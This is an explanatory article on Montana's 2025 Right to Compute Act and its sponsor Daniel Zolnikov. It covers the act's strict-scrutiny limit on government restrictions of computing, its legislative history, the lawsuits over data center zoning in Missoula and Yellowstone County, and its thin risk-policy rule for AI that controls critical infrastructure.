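# Daniel Zolnikov and Montana's Right to Compute Act

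## Zolnikov's record on privacy and his case for a right to compute

Montana's legislature passed the Right to Compute Act as Senate Bill 212 in 2025. The act forbids state and local governments from restricting the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources unless they can show that the restriction is necessary for a public purpose of the highest order. It also requires an organization that lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as a dam or an oil refinery, to write a risk management policy.

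Daniel Zolnikov, the act's sponsor and a Republican from Billings, entered the Montana House of Representatives in January 2013, three weeks before his 26th birthday. He later chaired its committee on federal relations, energy and telecommunications. In 2020 he lost a race for the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, and left the House for a job at an energy company. His wife, Katie Zolnikov, took over his seat. He returned to the legislature as a state senator in January 2023. Minutes from the Montana Legislature (2026) show him presiding over its interim committee on energy and technology, which works between sessions.

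Discussions of the act use two legal terms, strict scrutiny and preemption. Strict scrutiny is the test US courts apply to limits on fundamental rights such as free speech. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the limit goes no further than that interest requires. Most laws face a much easier test and need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis from a firm that tracks state bills, calls strict scrutiny very difficult to satisfy. Preemption occurs when a law overrides one from a lower level of government, as when a federal statute overrides a state statute or a state statute overrides a county ordinance.

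### From location warrants to brain data

During Zolnikov's first session, a "black helicopter award" sat on his desk as a joke about his privacy bills, which some people likened to conspiracy theories. A few months later, Edward Snowden disclosed the National Security Agency's surveillance programs, as Murphy (2025) recounts in a profile for the University of Montana's legislative news service. The disclosures made the concerns behind the bills harder to dismiss.

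Zolnikov's House Bill 603 of 2013 made Montana the first state to require government agencies to get a search warrant before they obtain the location of someone's phone, with exceptions for emergencies and a few other cases. The law does not restrict companies. It limits the data police can give an AI system that works out a person's habits from their movements, because they generally need a judge's approval to obtain a phone's location.

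The Consumer Data Privacy Act, Senate Bill 384 of 2023, gives consumers rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold on them and to refuse its sale. It also lets them opt out of profiling, meaning automated analysis that predicts things like a person's finances, health or behavior. This right applies only when the profile is used in a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. As passed in 2023, the act therefore does not let a consumer opt out if a loan officer looks over the system's score before signing.

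The bill passed unanimously, and Zolnikov told Murphy that a small state had an advantage: "All the big power brokers don't have people on the ground here." But Microsoft, T-Mobile and Charter Communications all sent people to speak for the bill at its House hearing, according to minutes from the Montana Legislature (2023). The only opponent who testified came from the ACLU of Montana, a civil liberties group.

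Two years later Zolnikov tightened the act with Senate Bill 297. The original covered companies that control or process the data of at least 50,000 Montana consumers. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the amendments lowered this threshold to 25,000, about 2 percent of the state's population, and added protections for minors. They also let the attorney general impose fines of up to $7,500 per violation and removed the 60 days that companies had to fix a violation and avoid a penalty.

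Zolnikov's other main privacy law of 2025, Senate Bill 163, covers neural data, which Murphy describes as brain activity that an electronic device measures, processes and records. It extends his earlier law on genetic information. A company must get a consumer's express consent before it collects, uses or discloses this data. When he introduced the bill, Zolnikov predicted that advertisers would badly want brain data once devices like Neuralink's implants reach the market. He proposed establishing that "you own your thoughts" before that happens.

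The law requires consent before an AI system infers someone's mood from a headband's brain readings. It does not cover systems that infer mood from typing, voice or facial expression, because they measure no brain activity, though the general privacy act may still cover the data. Inference from text and faces is far more common today, so the law guards against a market that mostly does not exist yet. Zolnikov presents it that way himself, telling Pluribus News that if brain implants for "mental augmentation" take 20 years to arrive, Montana will be 20 years ahead.

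Besides his privacy laws, Zolnikov sponsored Senate Bill 178 of 2023, one of the country's first "right to mine" laws. It protects people who use computers to mine Bitcoin from what it calls undue discrimination or requirements. The Right to Compute Act extends similar protection to nearly all uses of computers.

### The argument for a fundamental right

Zolnikov's case starts from rights that Montanans already have. In the findings of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) it runs roughly as follows:

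1. The state constitution protects the right to acquire and possess property (Article II, section 3) and the freedom of expression (Article II, section 7).
2. These rights "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computers, software and networks.
3. A government that restricts private computing for lawful purposes therefore owes the kind of justification it would owe for restricting any other fundamental right.

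"Embody the notion of" is an oddly weak phrase for the step the argument depends on. Zolnikov defends that step by analogy to older technologies. "The right to compute is basically the right to use technology," he told Murphy, citing "tools, vehicles, printing press." Laws aimed at 21st-century technology trouble him because "those are today's tools." In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, he says he wants to make the right fundamental "because that's what a free-thinking society does."

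Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the bill in the same article because it would reverse the burden of proof, making innovators "innocent until proven guilty." The phrase is a fair description of strict scrutiny, but the argument borrows too much from criminal law, where the presumption of innocence protects people from punishment for things they may not have done. Most safety rules and permits deal with harm that has not happened yet, so requiring proof of guilt first would mean acting only after the harm had occurred.

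The case for the bill is also economic. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were going wrong on AI out of "fear mongering" and that "All it does is make it unfair to business." He wanted Montana to stand out as friendly to technology. In Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, he warns against a trap of "supporting big tech versus open (source)," out of concern that rules can shut out small developers who build AI for their own purposes. Right to Compute, a campaign website, presented the bill as a way to make Montana a "world-class destination" for data center investment. A 2024 report by the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, had listed the state's attractions: a cool, dry climate, a low risk of natural disaster, and existing fiber optic lines.

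The act goes much further than the economic case requires. A state that wants data centers can offer tax breaks or quick permits, and withdraw them if the deal turns out badly. Only the argument from rights explains why a county should have to meet the strictest test in constitutional law. The two arguments also concern different people. A hobbyist with a few graphics cards and a company with thousands of acres want different things from a county commission, but the act treats both as owners of computational resources.

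Zolnikov accepts some regulation of AI. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he told the Daily Montanan. He co-sponsored some restrictions in the same session, in three bills by Jill Cohenour, a Democrat. The bills covered sexually explicit images, real or digitally fabricated; rights in a person's name and likeness; and health insurers' use of AI in decisions about care. In December 2024 he had also signed an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, with about sixty legislators from other states. It appeared on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The signatories wanted state AI policy to be based on strong privacy law. They also called for consumers to know when an AI makes a consequential decision about them, and for human oversight of systems that manage critical infrastructure.

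The weakness of protecting computing first and restricting it later is that the restrictions may come too late. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the right-to-compute idea "deeply out of touch" and pointed to polls in which the public favors rules for AI. Polls do little to rebut a claim about fundamental rights, which are partly meant to hold even when a majority objects. His warning that lawmakers acted too late on social media and could do so again is harder to answer. Montana's legislature meets for 90 days every other year. Zolnikov told Murphy that with technology bills, "You only have one shot to do it and do it right," and the same calendar applies to the narrow restrictions that are supposed to follow. If a harm appears in the summer after a session, legislators may not pass a law against it for a year and a half.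 Until then, counties and agencies can respond only with measures that pass the act's test.

### Does a right to an end cover every tool?

Right to Compute, the campaign site, makes the best case for Zolnikov's second step. It argues that free speech would mean little if it protected only the unaided voice and the state could ban publishing and telephones. American courts accept this point within limits. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, because a special tax on the supplies a press uses is a tax on the press. But newspapers still pay general sales taxes, and courts don't require a compelling interest to apply fire codes and zoning rules to their printing plants. The press is protected because it serves speech, and a rule that applies equally to other businesses, such as bakeries, does not usually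 trigger that protection.

Vehicles, which are on Zolnikov's own list, are a counterexample. People drive to work, to church and to political meetings, yet states license drivers, register cars and set speed limits, and courts don't apply anything close to strict scrutiny to these rules.

So the argument holds for some restrictions on computing and fails for others. A ban on running a language model at home, or a license requirement for publishing open-source AI code, would directly affect expression. The act's operative sentence allows for this distinction because it covers restrictions that infringe on the rights to property and free expression. But property rights support the argument much less than speech rights do. Nearly every land-use rule restricts what owners may do with their property, and courts have let legislatures make such rules for a century, so if owning a computer were enough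 to trigger strict scrutiny, it would have more legal protection than a house.

Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, reports that when Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Broadview, residents filled Yellowstone County meetings with complaints about water consumption and energy rates. The commissioners could not tell whether the act left them any power to respond. The residents were not objecting to any expression the data center might carry.

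### Privacy laws as limits on computing

Zolnikov's privacy laws restrict computing as the Right to Compute Act defines it. The act's definition of computational resources covers anything that helps to process, store, transmit or use data, including software and algorithms. The Consumer Data Privacy Act limits what companies may do with data, and the neural data law stops them from processing neural data without consent. Another of his 2025 bills goes further and bans medical and research facilities outright from using genetic sequencing software from hostile nations such as China.

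Zolnikov reconciles his support for privacy with the right to compute by treating personal data as property. In American Thinker's *Montana* (2025), an interview on a conservative opinion site two months after the act became law, he says, "You don't get to innovate with my data without my consent," but adds that anyone may innovate freely "as long as you're not crossing my property lines." On this view the two positions don't conflict, because property rights support the right to compute but don't extend it to other people's property.

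This fits the neural data law well, since express consent works much like an owner's permission to enter. It fits the others less well:

- A law against trespass binds every trespasser. The Consumer Data Privacy Act generally binds only companies with data on 25,000 or more consumers, which is how a legislature writes a business regulation.
- Much personal data has two parties to it. A purchase record describes the shop's sale as much as the customer's habits, and the property analogy does not say whose land it is.
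- A model can infer a person's health or politics from patterns in other people's data, all of it given with consent. It is hard to say which line the model has crossed.
- The sequencing ban applies whether or not the patient agrees to the software. It makes sense as a security measure and hardly at all as a defense of the patient's property.

The act's other foundation, free expression, adds to Zolnikov's difficulty because companies can already challenge privacy laws on free-speech grounds. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing, on the ground that it burdened speech. Such challenges become more useful to companies as a state links computing more closely to expression.

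Montana's constitution offers a better way to reconcile privacy laws with the right to compute, though Zolnikov does not make this argument in these interviews. Article II, section 10 expressly protects individual privacy and allows infringement only for a compelling state interest. The state could therefore plausibly argue that protecting privacy is itself a compelling interest under the Right to Compute Act. The act does not include privacy among its examples of such interests, but the list is open-ended. This argument would save a law that requires consent for brain data, but it would be weaker for a rule only loosely related to privacy. Every law would still have to be narrowly tailored.

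Throughout his record, Zolnikov has been suspicious of anyone who gets power over individuals through technology. He told American Thinker that technology companies with "a huge say in our lives" impede freedom in their own way. In a statement on the signing of the act, published in Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, he praised it for "restraining the government." The privacy laws mostly restrain companies, while the act mostly restrains governments and requires only one thing of companies, a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. But companies own most of the world's computing power, so a law that shields owners of computers from government also shields the firms he worries about.

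### Passage in 2025

The bill came out of the Frontier Institute, a think tank whose board includes Zolnikov. He was already connected to the institute in 2021, when he was out of office, according to sources cited by InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups. Tanner Avery, who directs the institute's technology work, told Pluribus News that the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills introduced in state legislatures the year before. *Right to compute explained*, published by State Policy Network, an association of such think tanks, credits the act's passage to Avery's team.

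LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) shows that drafting began in September 2024, before Zolnikov signed the open letter that December. He introduced the bill on 24 January 2025. The Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee scheduled its hearing for 4 February, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 212* (2025), and the Frontier Institute's statement of support has the same date. The bill histories list no witnesses for that hearing or for the House hearing in March. The committee amended the bill on 25 February. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows that Zolnikov requested an amendment that replaced a requirement to be able to shut down AI in critical infrastructure with the risk management policy.

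Olness and Dietrich (2025), in *2025 Capitol Tracker*, break the later votes down by party:

| Date (2025) | Stage | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Senate committee, as amended | 13–0 | all in favor | all in favor |
| 28 February | Senate, second reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 1 March | Senate, third reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 21 March | House Business and Labor Committee | 20–0 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
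| 27 March | House, second reading | 61–39 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
| 28 March | House, third reading | 61–38 | 58–0 | 3–38 |

The act passed the Senate with the "broad bipartisan support" that State Policy Network attributes to its passage as a whole, but 39 of the 42 House Democrats voted against it. Six days earlier, all eight Democrats on the House committee had voted for the same text, which the committee approved without amendment. The vote records don't include a reason for the change.

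Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April 2025, and it took effect at once.

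## How the act limits state and local restrictions on computing

The part of the Right to Compute Act that restrains government is one sentence long. Under section 3, any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." A court applying that sentence has to work through five questions, and Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) supplies most of the terms:

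1. Is there a government action? The term covers any law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that a state or local body enacts. It must restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources by their owner or the owner's invitees, such as a cloud company's customers.
2. Does the action restrict private ownership or use of computational resources? These include any tool, system or infrastructure that facilitates computation or the handling of data, from sensors and networks to cryptography.
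3. Is the purpose of the computing lawful? The act does not define "lawful."
4. Does the government have a compelling interest? This means an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve.
5. Is the measure narrowly tailored? The act leaves this term undefined too. In constitutional law it means restricting no more than the purpose requires.

The act lists four compelling interests and leaves the list open:

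- getting operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or abating common law nuisances that physical data center infrastructure creates

The nuisance item matters most in zoning disputes. A common law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with something the public shares. Persistent noise, fumes and vibration are the usual examples. Because the item covers prevention, a county can act before a facility starts operating. It must still show that a nuisance is likely, and a hum from cooling fans is not automatically a nuisance just because a neighbor can hear it. Higher electricity bills almost certainly aren't a nuisance,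 so a county worried about rates would have to argue for an interest that the act does not list.

Two deletions make that argument easier. The introduced bill accepted only compelling interests "in public health or safety," and it counted a "fee" among government actions. Successive prints from the Montana Legislature show that lawmakers removed both phrases after the amendment that added the risk management policy. A government can therefore cite an economic interest, at least in principle. A county that charges data centers for the roads or water they use can also argue that the act doesn't cover the charge, though the act still covers ordinances, which could include one that imposes a ruinous fee.

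### Gaps in the drafting

Section 2, which contains the legislature's findings, applies the test to "any restrictions" on computing. Section 3 covers government actions that restrict computing, but adds the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." If the clause describes all such actions, lawmakers were declaring that every restriction on computing infringes these rights, and every restriction must pass the test. If the clause instead limits which actions are covered, a challenger must first prove an infringement. Most zoning and safety rules would then not have to pass the test, because courts don't ordinarily treat them as infringing fundamental rights.

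Grammar favors the broad reading. The comma and the singular "infringes" suggest that the phrase describes restricting in general, and "any restrictions" in section 2 supports this. But courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the broad reading gives this one none. Courts also usually treat findings as help in interpreting a statute's commands, not as commands themselves. The narrow reading raises its own questions, such as whether a restriction must infringe both property and expression, and whether a company is one of the "citizens." It would also make the act little more than a restatement of existing constitutional law, which can't be what its sponsors wanted.

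The phrase "for lawful purposes" creates a different problem. If the legislature makes it a crime to train a certain kind of AI model, nobody can train one for a lawful purpose, so the act's test would not apply. Read that way, the phrase would exempt every ban from the act, since any ban makes the banned thing unlawful. A court would more likely ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the measure being challenged. That reading works well enough for challenges to city rules, because a zoning code can make a data center unlawful at one address without making hosting websites an unlawful purpose. It works less well for challenges to state laws, because the legislature decides what is a crime in Montana.

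### What an ordinary statute can do

The test in section 3 binds only state and local bodies. A federal agency, a landlord or a homeowners' association can restrict computing as before, and neighbors can still sue a data center for nuisance. The act sets no penalty for a government that violates it and creates no express right to sue. Montana's law on declaratory judgments still lets people ask a judge whether an ordinance that affects their rights is valid. If the ordinance conflicts with the act, the act preempts it.

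The act is much weaker against other statutes. One legislature cannot bind the next, so lawmakers can repeal the act, write an exception to it, or pass a later, more specific law that conflicts with it, and courts would normally apply the later law. A guest columnist in the Flathead Beacon has requested a bill for the 2027 session to ban large data centers statewide. If the bill passed, the act would not block the ban. Opponents would have to persuade a court that the state constitution itself protects computing, and the findings in section 2 of the act don't bind judges on what the constitution means.

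Zolnikov told Pluribus News that he wanted to go the opposite way from other states because "there's been a lot of very bad AI legislation." But the act is worst at stopping legislation. It has the most force against county zoning, city ordinances and agency rules, all of which rank below a statute.

Section 9 puts the act in Title 2, chapter 10 of the state code, "State agency actions affecting private property," and applies the rest of that chapter to it. The chapter's older part, the Private Property Assessment Act, requires state agencies to check whether certain proposed rules and permit decisions would unconstitutionally take or damage private property. The act's placement supports treating the right to compute as mainly a property right, and it may require agencies to run the same check on rules about computing. It does little for someone in a dispute with a city or county, because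 the duty to assess applies to state agencies.

Montana's law on Bitcoin mining is more specific than the Right to Compute Act. Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars local governments from imposing requirements on a mining business that they don't also impose on data centers, and from keeping such a business out of an area zoned for industry. A county attorney can tell from the text how to follow the mining law, but has to guess how a judge would apply the general test in the Right to Compute Act.

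### CubCloud's lawsuit against Missoula

A judge may soon have to apply that test in a case from Missoula. Fairbanks reported in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* that by July 2026 the city's new zoning code allowed data centers only in heavy industrial areas, and its zoning map had no such areas. A developer would need a rezoning, which both the planning commission and the city council must approve. The rules still allowed a data center that took up less than half of a facility. Weiss (2026) reported in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* that in October the council closed what city staff called a "loophole" by broadening the definition of a data center. The definition now depends on how a business uses its equipment rather than on floor area, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026), a summary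 on a Montana business site.

CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, had computing equipment in about 20 percent of its building and so complied with the old rule. It sued the city on 4 November, arguing that the new rule stops it from expanding. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona, represents CubCloud through the Big Sky Legal Project, which belongs to the Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the bill.

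The early questions favor CubCloud. A zoning ordinance is a government action, and servers are computational resources. The city could answer that it regulates only land and that CubCloud may own any number of servers elsewhere. That argument was stronger under the old rule, which used floor area and so applied to buildings. The new definition singles out computing because it is based on what the equipment does. CubCloud's purpose, running an AI business, is lawful unless the ordinance itself can make it unlawful.

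The extra clause in section 3 may be the city's best chance of ending the case early. If CubCloud has to prove an infringement of fundamental rights, it must explain why a limit on its expansion is worse than the limits zoning puts on a brewery or a body shop.

CubCloud contends that the city has no compelling interest and that the ordinance is not narrowly tailored. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said in a press release that the ordinance "targets data centers because it considers them the wrong type of business." Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, also quotes his argument about tailoring, which is that a rule aimed at excessive noise, light or pollution would not have applied to CubCloud.

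The city can cite decent evidence of a compelling interest. A cryptocurrency mine operated at the Bonner Mill Industrial Park, outside the city, from 2017 to 2020, and its noise and energy use led Missoula County to adopt rules for such facilities in 2021. Preventing similar noise fits the nuisance item in the act's list of compelling interests.

The city's case looks weak on tailoring. An ordinance that leaves no district open to data centers treats some servers in a fifth of a building the same as a campus with its own power plants. Limits on noise at the property line, or on generators and water use, would address the harm without restricting CubCloud if it caused none. The city can reply that the ban isn't absolute because rezoning remains possible. But council member Kristen Jordan is preparing a proposal for a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones, which would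 close that route too.

City Attorney Ryan Sudbury has said the city will defend the zoning change if CubCloud serves it with the suit. MATR reported on 10 November that the city had not yet responded, and news coverage from the following days mentions no ruling.

Missoula County, which zones the land outside the city, has moved more slowly. Its commissioners approved a one-year moratorium in July 2026, which they can extend once for another year. Montana counties can adopt this kind of interim zoning only in an emergency, and the resolution cited noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use. Many residents wanted a longer pause, but John Hart, a county attorney, told them that the county has no authority to ban data centers permanently. Fairbanks (2026) reports in *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* that in November the commissioners accepted a study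 of the impacts and told staff to draft new zoning rules.

A study that ties each rule to a particular harm is about the best evidence of narrow tailoring a county can produce. Even so, some existing rules will be hard to defend. Since 2021 the county has required data centers to use new renewable energy that would not otherwise have reached the grid, which is hard to justify as protecting neighbors because the source of a building's electricity does not disturb them. The legislature may also intervene, and Commissioner Josh Slotnick said before the July vote that it has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done."

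### The Yellowstone County dispute

Quantica's 5,000-acre proposal near Broadview, in Yellowstone County, is far larger. The company has applied to connect 7,235 megawatts of capacity, roughly ten times the load that NorthWestern Energy, the state's largest utility, serves in all of Montana, according to Drew in *Montana voters seek oversight of data center construction*. Kassi Solberg, a Broadview resident, responded with a ballot initiative that would require companies to get approval from two-thirds of registered voters before building or expanding a data center. Her petition drew more than 7,000 signatures, as Vanderby reports, but needed 16,650 to reach the November ballot. If the threshold counts all registered voters, including those who don't vote, a data center would be rejected whenever turnout fell below two-thirds, even if every vote cast was in favor.

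An initiative like that would probably fail the act's test, because it applies to every data center whatever its effects. But the county went to court over it in July 2026 on grounds that don't depend on the act. In a passage of its complaint quoted by KXLF, a Montana television station, the county argues that the initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority." Deputy County Attorney Steve Williams relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent case in which the Montana Supreme Court rejected a citizens' initiative on wind farms because it exceeded counties' zoning authority. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) quotes Williams calling the case "almost directly on point."

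Solberg's group accused the county of planning the suit for weeks without telling petitioners, according to KXLF's *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality of data-center initiative*. A new initiative followed that would require the county to "immediately" disclose communications between its employees and anyone in the data center industry, and to hand over copies. In October the commissioners voted 3–0 to seek a ruling on its validity. Tollefson (2026) reports in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center* that they consider the wording legally invalid. The act gives the county no obvious objection to the initiative, because disclosing the county's own communications doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer.

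The act does affect the commissioners. "We don't know what we have the power to do," their chair, Mark Morse, told Vanderby in September. Under *Edlund*, residents have to go back to the commissioners, who hold the zoning power, and the act gives the commissioners a reason to hesitate. But the act is not a complete excuse. Solberg says the commissioners themselves suggested interim zoning to her, then failed to act when she submitted signatures from landowners next to the Quantica site. Missoula County used interim zoning that same summer, while the act was in force.

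### Objections and replies

Morse's uncertainty illustrates the complaint that the act's terms are vague. Under a literal reading, a diesel generator that keeps servers running and the power line to the building are both infrastructure that facilitates computation. "Demonstrably necessary" doesn't specify how much evidence a county needs. Constitutional rights use equally general terms, and courts have made them workable, but that took decades of cases, and a county attorney has to advise the commissioners now.

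Critics also see the act as favoring companies. *Press Pause on Data Centers*, a campaign page from the Montana conservation group Northern Plains Resource Council, says developers "don't have any rules they have to follow" and calls for a two-year pause. The state Democratic Party endorsed a two-year moratorium in June. The complaint about rules is exaggerated. Quantica points to "robust existing guardrails" in state laws and permits, and the act repeals none of them, though it could expose some to challenge. The concern about favoring companies is better founded, because data center developers nearly always need something from a county, while hobbyists rarely have to fight one over a home computer. CubCloud, a local firm using a fifth of its building, is a sympathetic plaintiff for the act's supporters, but a broad ruling in its favor would also help Quantica.

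Roland's argument in the CubCloud case implies that cities may still regulate noise, light and pollution, as long as they go no further than those harms require. This reply to concerns about local control is a reasonable reading of the act, but it does little to address energy and water use. Missoula County's planning director, Karen Hughes, called energy and water use the crux of the county's emergency, and Broadview's residents also complained about them.

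For electricity, at least, Zolnikov has discussed a state-level remedy. A draft bill would give the Public Service Commission more say over how utilities supply data centers, States Newsroom reports, and both a conservation group and a group of large industrial customers support it. Zolnikov said the bill addresses only power that the commission already oversees. A state commission is better placed than a county to stop a utility from passing a data center's costs on to other customers. But it is further from Broadview, where residents want a say over whether the project goes ahead at all.

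Elsewhere in Montana, private decisions about land ended two data center proposals before any court had to rule. Krambu, an Idaho company, lost its proposed 29-megawatt data center at Bonner when the property's owner, Mike Heisey, withdrew his signature from the application after hearing the public's concerns. In Butte, Sabey dropped its plans after a neighboring company used a right of first refusal on the land. The act did not apply to either decision because neither was a government action.

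## The rule for critical infrastructure controlled by AI

Section 4 of the act requires the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the AI system, to write a risk management policy when the system controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part." The bill Zolnikov introduced in January 2025 would have required much more.

### What the amendment removed

The first print of the bill from the Montana Legislature dealt mainly with getting control back from the AI:

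| | Introduced bill | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control a facility at least in part | Only "critical" ones, with exceptions |
| Human control | Deployer must be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
| Full shutdown | Deployer must consider the disruption it may cause | No requirement |
| Written policy | Must include a fallback mechanism and a plan for operating without the AI | Must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework |
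| Upkeep | Deployer must implement the policy, test it and review it every year | No requirement |
| Timing | Not stated | "After deploying the system" |

Zolnikov's bill, as introduced, would have written into law a version of the human oversight that his open letter had called for, but his amendment removed it. Neither the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment nor the Daily Montanan's report on the Senate debate gives a reason for the change.

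The new wording probably came, directly or through another state's bill, from Colorado's AI act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The two texts have nearly the same list of exempt software and sentence about frameworks. But Colorado's act, as passed, required deployers to implement their policy and keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Montana kept the references to standards but left out those duties.

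Many descriptions of the act still include the deleted duties. The amendment corrected the bill's official title, but the short title that LegiScan and Olness and Dietrich display still ends with "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure." That wording was misleading even in January, because the introduced bill required the ability to shut down the AI, not the infrastructure it controlled. *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a slide deck by O'Connor, the chief lawyer of Montana's labor department, shows the short title directly above a quotation of the enacted duty, which doesn't mention shutdowns.

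Other accounts describe duties from the introduced bill as if they were law. Five days after the signing, the Right to Compute campaign issued a press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). It credits the act with "two essential safeguards," an annual review and "a shutdown mechanism allowing reversion to human control within a reasonable time." The press release puts the shutdown wording in quotation marks, but neither version of the bill contains it. This error was more harmful than an ordinary slip because the press release offered the two safeguards as evidence that the act balances innovation with safety. Western Montana News repeated both claims. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025), a policy database entry, describes only the introduced duties and lists the bill as still under deliberation.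 MultiState correctly reported the deletion of these duties within about a week of the signing.

### Which facilities count

The act borrows its definition of a critical infrastructure facility from a 2021 law on trespass. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) lists 22 kinds, including power plants, electrical control centers, water treatment plants, telephone switching offices, railroad tracks, dams and prisons. Size mostly doesn't matter, so the definition covers a small town's pump station as well as an oil refinery. Hospitals, banks and data centers are not on the list. Legislators wrote the list to protect sites from intruders and vandals, so it differs somewhat from a list of places where a software failure could kill people.

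In the same session, the Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) added broadband and wired communications to the trespass law. It also dropped the requirement that most facilities have a fence or no-entry signs to count. Under the old wording, the rule would not have covered an AI system that controlled an unfenced, unmarked power line.

### Which AI systems count

The rule applies to a system only if it meets three conditions. The system must be based on machine learning, so control software that only follows rules written by engineers is outside the act, however much it controls. It must control the facility at least in part. It must also make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in making one.

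Montana's act does not define "consequential decision." In Colorado's act, the term meant a decision with significant effects on someone's access to things like jobs, loans, housing or health care. An AI system that opens a dam's spillway does not make that kind of decision. If a Montana court adopted Colorado's meaning, section 4 would apply to almost nothing, so a court would more likely use the ordinary meaning, a decision with important consequences. A utility's lawyer could still argue in good faith for Colorado's meaning.

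The Montana Legislature's final text then makes exceptions for three groups of systems:

- **Limited tasks.** These are narrow procedural tasks, improving the result of work a person has already finished, preparing for an assessment, and detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them. A model that drafts a maintenance schedule for an engineer to approve would probably qualify.
- **Common software.** The list runs from spreadsheets and spell-checkers to firewalls, networking and cybersecurity tools, and ends with "similar technologies."
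- **Chatbots.** The exception covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, answer questions or generate content, if an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content.

The exceptions for common software and chatbots in Colorado's act no longer applied once the technology made a consequential decision. Montana's act has no such condition, so a cybersecurity tool that can cut a substation off from its control center is exempt by category, even though a mistake could black out a town. Telephone and broadband networks are critical infrastructure, yet an AI system that routes their traffic may be exempt as networking technology.

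The chatbot exception is the most likely to cause trouble. Companies now use language models as agents that operate other software, and commercial models generally come with an acceptable use policy. An agent that adjusts valves at a water plant does more than communicate, so a court should hold that the exception doesn't cover it. But the exception applies to a "technology" rather than a use of it, so the plant's operator could argue that the agent is covered.

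### What the policy must contain

The duty itself takes up two sentences in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The policy must be reasonable and must consider the guidance in one of several frameworks. The first is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that published it in 2023 for voluntary use. It groups its advice under four headings:

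1. *Govern*: decide who in the organization answers for the risks of AI.
2. *Map*: work out what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm.
3. *Measure*: test the system and track how it performs.
4. *Manage*: decide which risks to deal with first, and plan for failures.

Under "manage," NIST advises organizations to decide whether a deployment should go ahead and to have a way to override or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The shutdown duty that Zolnikov removed is therefore still in the framework as advice. A deployer must consider this advice but may reject it or choose another framework.

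The act's second option, the "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard," is almost certainly a mistaken reference to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organizations should manage AI. Colorado's act cited 42001 in the corresponding place. The February amendment introduced the error, which is still in the code. It has little effect, because the act also accepts any other nationally or internationally recognized framework, including 42001.

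A plan "prepared under federal requirements" also counts as compliance, so large utilities don't have to write the same document twice. But the act doesn't require the federal plan to address AI. Power companies already prepare plans under federal reliability rules for recovering from cyberattacks and restoring service after a blackout. Read literally, the act might let one of those plans satisfy section 4 even if it contains nothing about the AI system, though a court would probably expect the plan to cover the relevant risks.

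The act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for not having one. The deployer doesn't have to file it with a regulator, test it or revise it when the system changes. The introduced bill required deployers to "implement" a policy, but the act requires them only to "develop" one, so a company could arguably comply by writing a policy that its staff never read. The most likely sanction is a lawsuit after an accident. Injured people could cite a missing or careless policy as evidence of negligence, though they would still have to show that it contributed to the harm.

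No later statute has filled these gaps, because the legislature has not met in regular session since spring 2025. The other 2025 Montana AI bills that O'Connor summarizes concern deepfakes, people's likenesses and government use of AI. The slides quote the infrastructure duty but give no advice on how to meet it.

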